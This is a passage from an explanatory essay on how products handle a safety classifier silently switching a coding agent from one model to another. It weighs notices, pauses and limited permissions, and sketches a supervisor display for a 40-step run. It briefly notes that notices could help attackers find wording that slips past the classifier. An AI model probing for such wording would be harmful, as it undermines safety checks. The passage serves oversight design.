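A product can switch silently, switch and notify, pause for a decision, or switch with limited permissions until someone reviews the work.

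| Design | Where it exists | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch silently | ChatGPT in September 2025; reportedly Codex before the February 2026 warning | Work continues without interruption | The supervisor plans around the wrong model |
| Switch and notify | Anthropic's apps; Codex after the warning | Work continues, and the supervisor can react | People may miss the notice or stop reading it |
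| Pause for a decision | Anthropic's apps with automatic switching off | The supervisor can decide before the new model acts | The run waits until somebody answers |
| Limit permissions until review | A proposal that combines existing controls | The new model can work but can't do much lasting harm | Some steps fail, and somebody has to do the review |

Products have used three of these designs, which shows that they are workable but not that users notice the switch or make better decisions afterwards. Anthropic's help articles and OpenAI's announcements give no figures on either outcome.

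Switching models silently can improve security, because a notice would immediately show an attacker which requests trigger the classifier and help them find wording that gets through. A message about changing models could also be an unwelcome interruption for someone in distress. But the Codex user found GPT-5.2's name in an ordinary log. When the serving model is that easy to look up, silence does little to stop an attacker who checks the log, and it still misleads supervisors who rely on the screen.

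Notices avoid that deception and keep the work moving, but there can be too many of them. Anthropic calls Fable 5's safeguards "intentionally broad", so a team that works on login systems may see many switches. Suppose 30 of its runs change models in a week, and two of those produce a mistake that a supervisor would catch by reviewing the run promptly. The other 28 notices are accurate but give the supervisor nothing useful to do. After a few weeks like that, people may dismiss the important notices along with the rest.

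Pausing lets the supervisor choose how to proceed, provided that somebody is there. With the invented error rates from the login example, the chance of a serious mistake is about 41% if B takes the 13 steps and 12% if A does. If such a mistake takes 20 hours to repair, keeping A on the job saves almost six hours on average, far more than the two minutes the decision takes. This calculation assumes that the supervisor can get A back, for example by removing the security notice from the context. If only B is available, the supervisor can use the pause to plan a review or take over the sensitive part, but pausing doesn't reduce B's error rate.

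The delay from a pause also depends on when it happens. If the run stops at 3 a.m. and the supervisor arrives at 9, the team loses six hours, perhaps because of a false alarm. The files from steps 1 to 16 are still there, but other jobs may be waiting for the result. Frequent prompts have the same problem as frequent notices, because a person who has approved the last 20 switches will probably approve the next one without much thought. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5.6 is more practical for an unattended run because it uses an automated check during the wait.

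Limiting permissions is a compromise between letting the agent continue and stopping it. When the serving model changes, the orchestrator lets the new model read files and edit a separate copy of the project, but blocks it from publishing code, sending messages or changing live data. Codex already has most of the controls this requires. It can restrict an agent to reading, or to editing inside the project, and in version-controlled projects each automation starts in its own working copy. OpenAI's documentation doesn't appear to describe a rule that tightens these controls when the model changes.

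OpenAI similarly advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person's approval, and block the action if no review is possible. This advice applies whichever model is running. A handoff would be a reasonable extra trigger for review, since the orchestrator usually carries out the tool calls and can check the serving model's name first.

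The permissions have to suit the task. In a read-only mode, B could study the security notice at step 17, but every attempt to edit the login code would fail, and B might waste the next 12 steps on workarounds. Letting B edit a separate copy of the code avoids this. The orchestrator should also keep the limits in place after A returns at step 30, until somebody has reviewed B's changes. A continues from B's edits, so if A then published the code under the original permissions, the unreviewed changes would go out with it.

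Limited permissions look like the best default for an unattended run with a separate copy of the files. The agent can finish the upgrade overnight, and the supervisor decides in the morning whether to publish it. A pause makes more sense when someone is at the screen or the next action is hard to undo. A notice alone is probably enough for low-stakes work that the supervisor will read in full anyway. If nobody on the team can do the reviews, however, limiting permissions after a hidden handoff only leaves a growing queue of unpublished work.

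### A display for the 40-step run

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 design guidelines that apply to most of these problems. The guidelines came from a review of 120 articles and were revised after two rounds of comments from practitioners, eight in the first round and 13 in the second. Under the guideline on modes, a display should keep the current mode permanently visible and show how the system works in that mode, what its goals are and what would make the mode change. The system should also announce a change clearly.

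Another guideline is to interrupt people no more than necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, from doing nothing to showing information, highlighting it, interrupting the user, stopping the work and taking control. A silent switch combines the two ends of this scale, because the software makes the decision for the user and displays nothing about it.

They also recommend displays that are always present, rather than pop-ups, when a situation is complex and uncertain. A handoff fits that description, since its effect on the work may appear many steps later or not at all. The login team could start with a strip that has one letter per step and stays at the top of the screen:

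```
AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA BBBBBBBBBBBBB AAAAAAAAAAA
1                17            30
```

A supervisor who opens the run after step 40 can see at once that B took a block of steps in the middle. Selecting a letter would open that step, with its tool calls and file changes. This design follows the advice to show an overview and the details together. Letters are also safer than colours alone, because some people can't tell the colours apart.

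Below the strip, one line describes the present state. In this example, B changes three files.

| Moment | Text on the display | How it gets attention |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | Model A is working, as requested. A safety check may hand the task to B. | Always visible, no alert |
| Step 17 | B replaced A after a cybersecurity check on the library's security notice. B cannot read A's reasoning. Publishing is off until review. | One alert, sent to the supervisor's phone if nobody is at the screen |
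| Step 22 | B has taken 6 steps and changed 2 login files. A may return at any time. | Always visible, no new alert |
| Step 30 | A is back and is working from a summary. B's 3 changed files still need review. | Highlighted, no alert |
| After step 40 | Finished. A took 27 steps and B took 13. Review B's 3 files before publishing. | Publishing stays off until somebody completes the review |

The alert at step 17 shows both the category and the material that triggered the check. The API may supply only the category, but the orchestrator can list what the agent had just read. The display should label that list as a guess about the trigger. The list would still help a developer like the one who complained on OpenAI's forum, and it would give an attacker little new information, because the attacker already knows what the agent read.

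Codex's notification has the right fields for the message at step 17, but it reports only changes away from the requested model. To announce A's return at step 30, the orchestrator must compare the requested and serving models at every step. The notification's thread field would help with subagents. A supervisor with five agents could have a strip for each, and the parent's strip could show a mark whenever one of its subagents changes models. The final report should name that subagent's part of the work, so a reader who never opens the strips knows which findings to check.

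Context can reduce the number of useless alerts. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose normal resting heart rate may keep setting off an alarm meant for other patients. Similarly, for a security team whose runs nearly always fall back, the display could show the fallback as normal and save the phone alert for something unusual, such as a switch in a project that has never had one or an edit by B to the password code.

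The display can't fully follow the guideline on modes, because nobody can specify what B will do worse. The team could add its own record to the display, for example (with invented figures) that reviewers sent back 20% of B's earlier login changes and 8% of A's. Real figures would be unreliable until the team had reviewed a fair number of changes. They would also be biased if B mostly gets the difficult security work, so the team should compare similar changes.

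Jalaeian and colleagues note that their guidelines still need testing in practice. The practitioners used them to score existing technologies and commented on the wording, which doesn't show that a display built this way prevents mistakes. The login team could test its version by planting a mistake in B's changes, giving some supervisors the strip and others a single notice at step 17, and counting how many in each group find the mistake before they publish the code.
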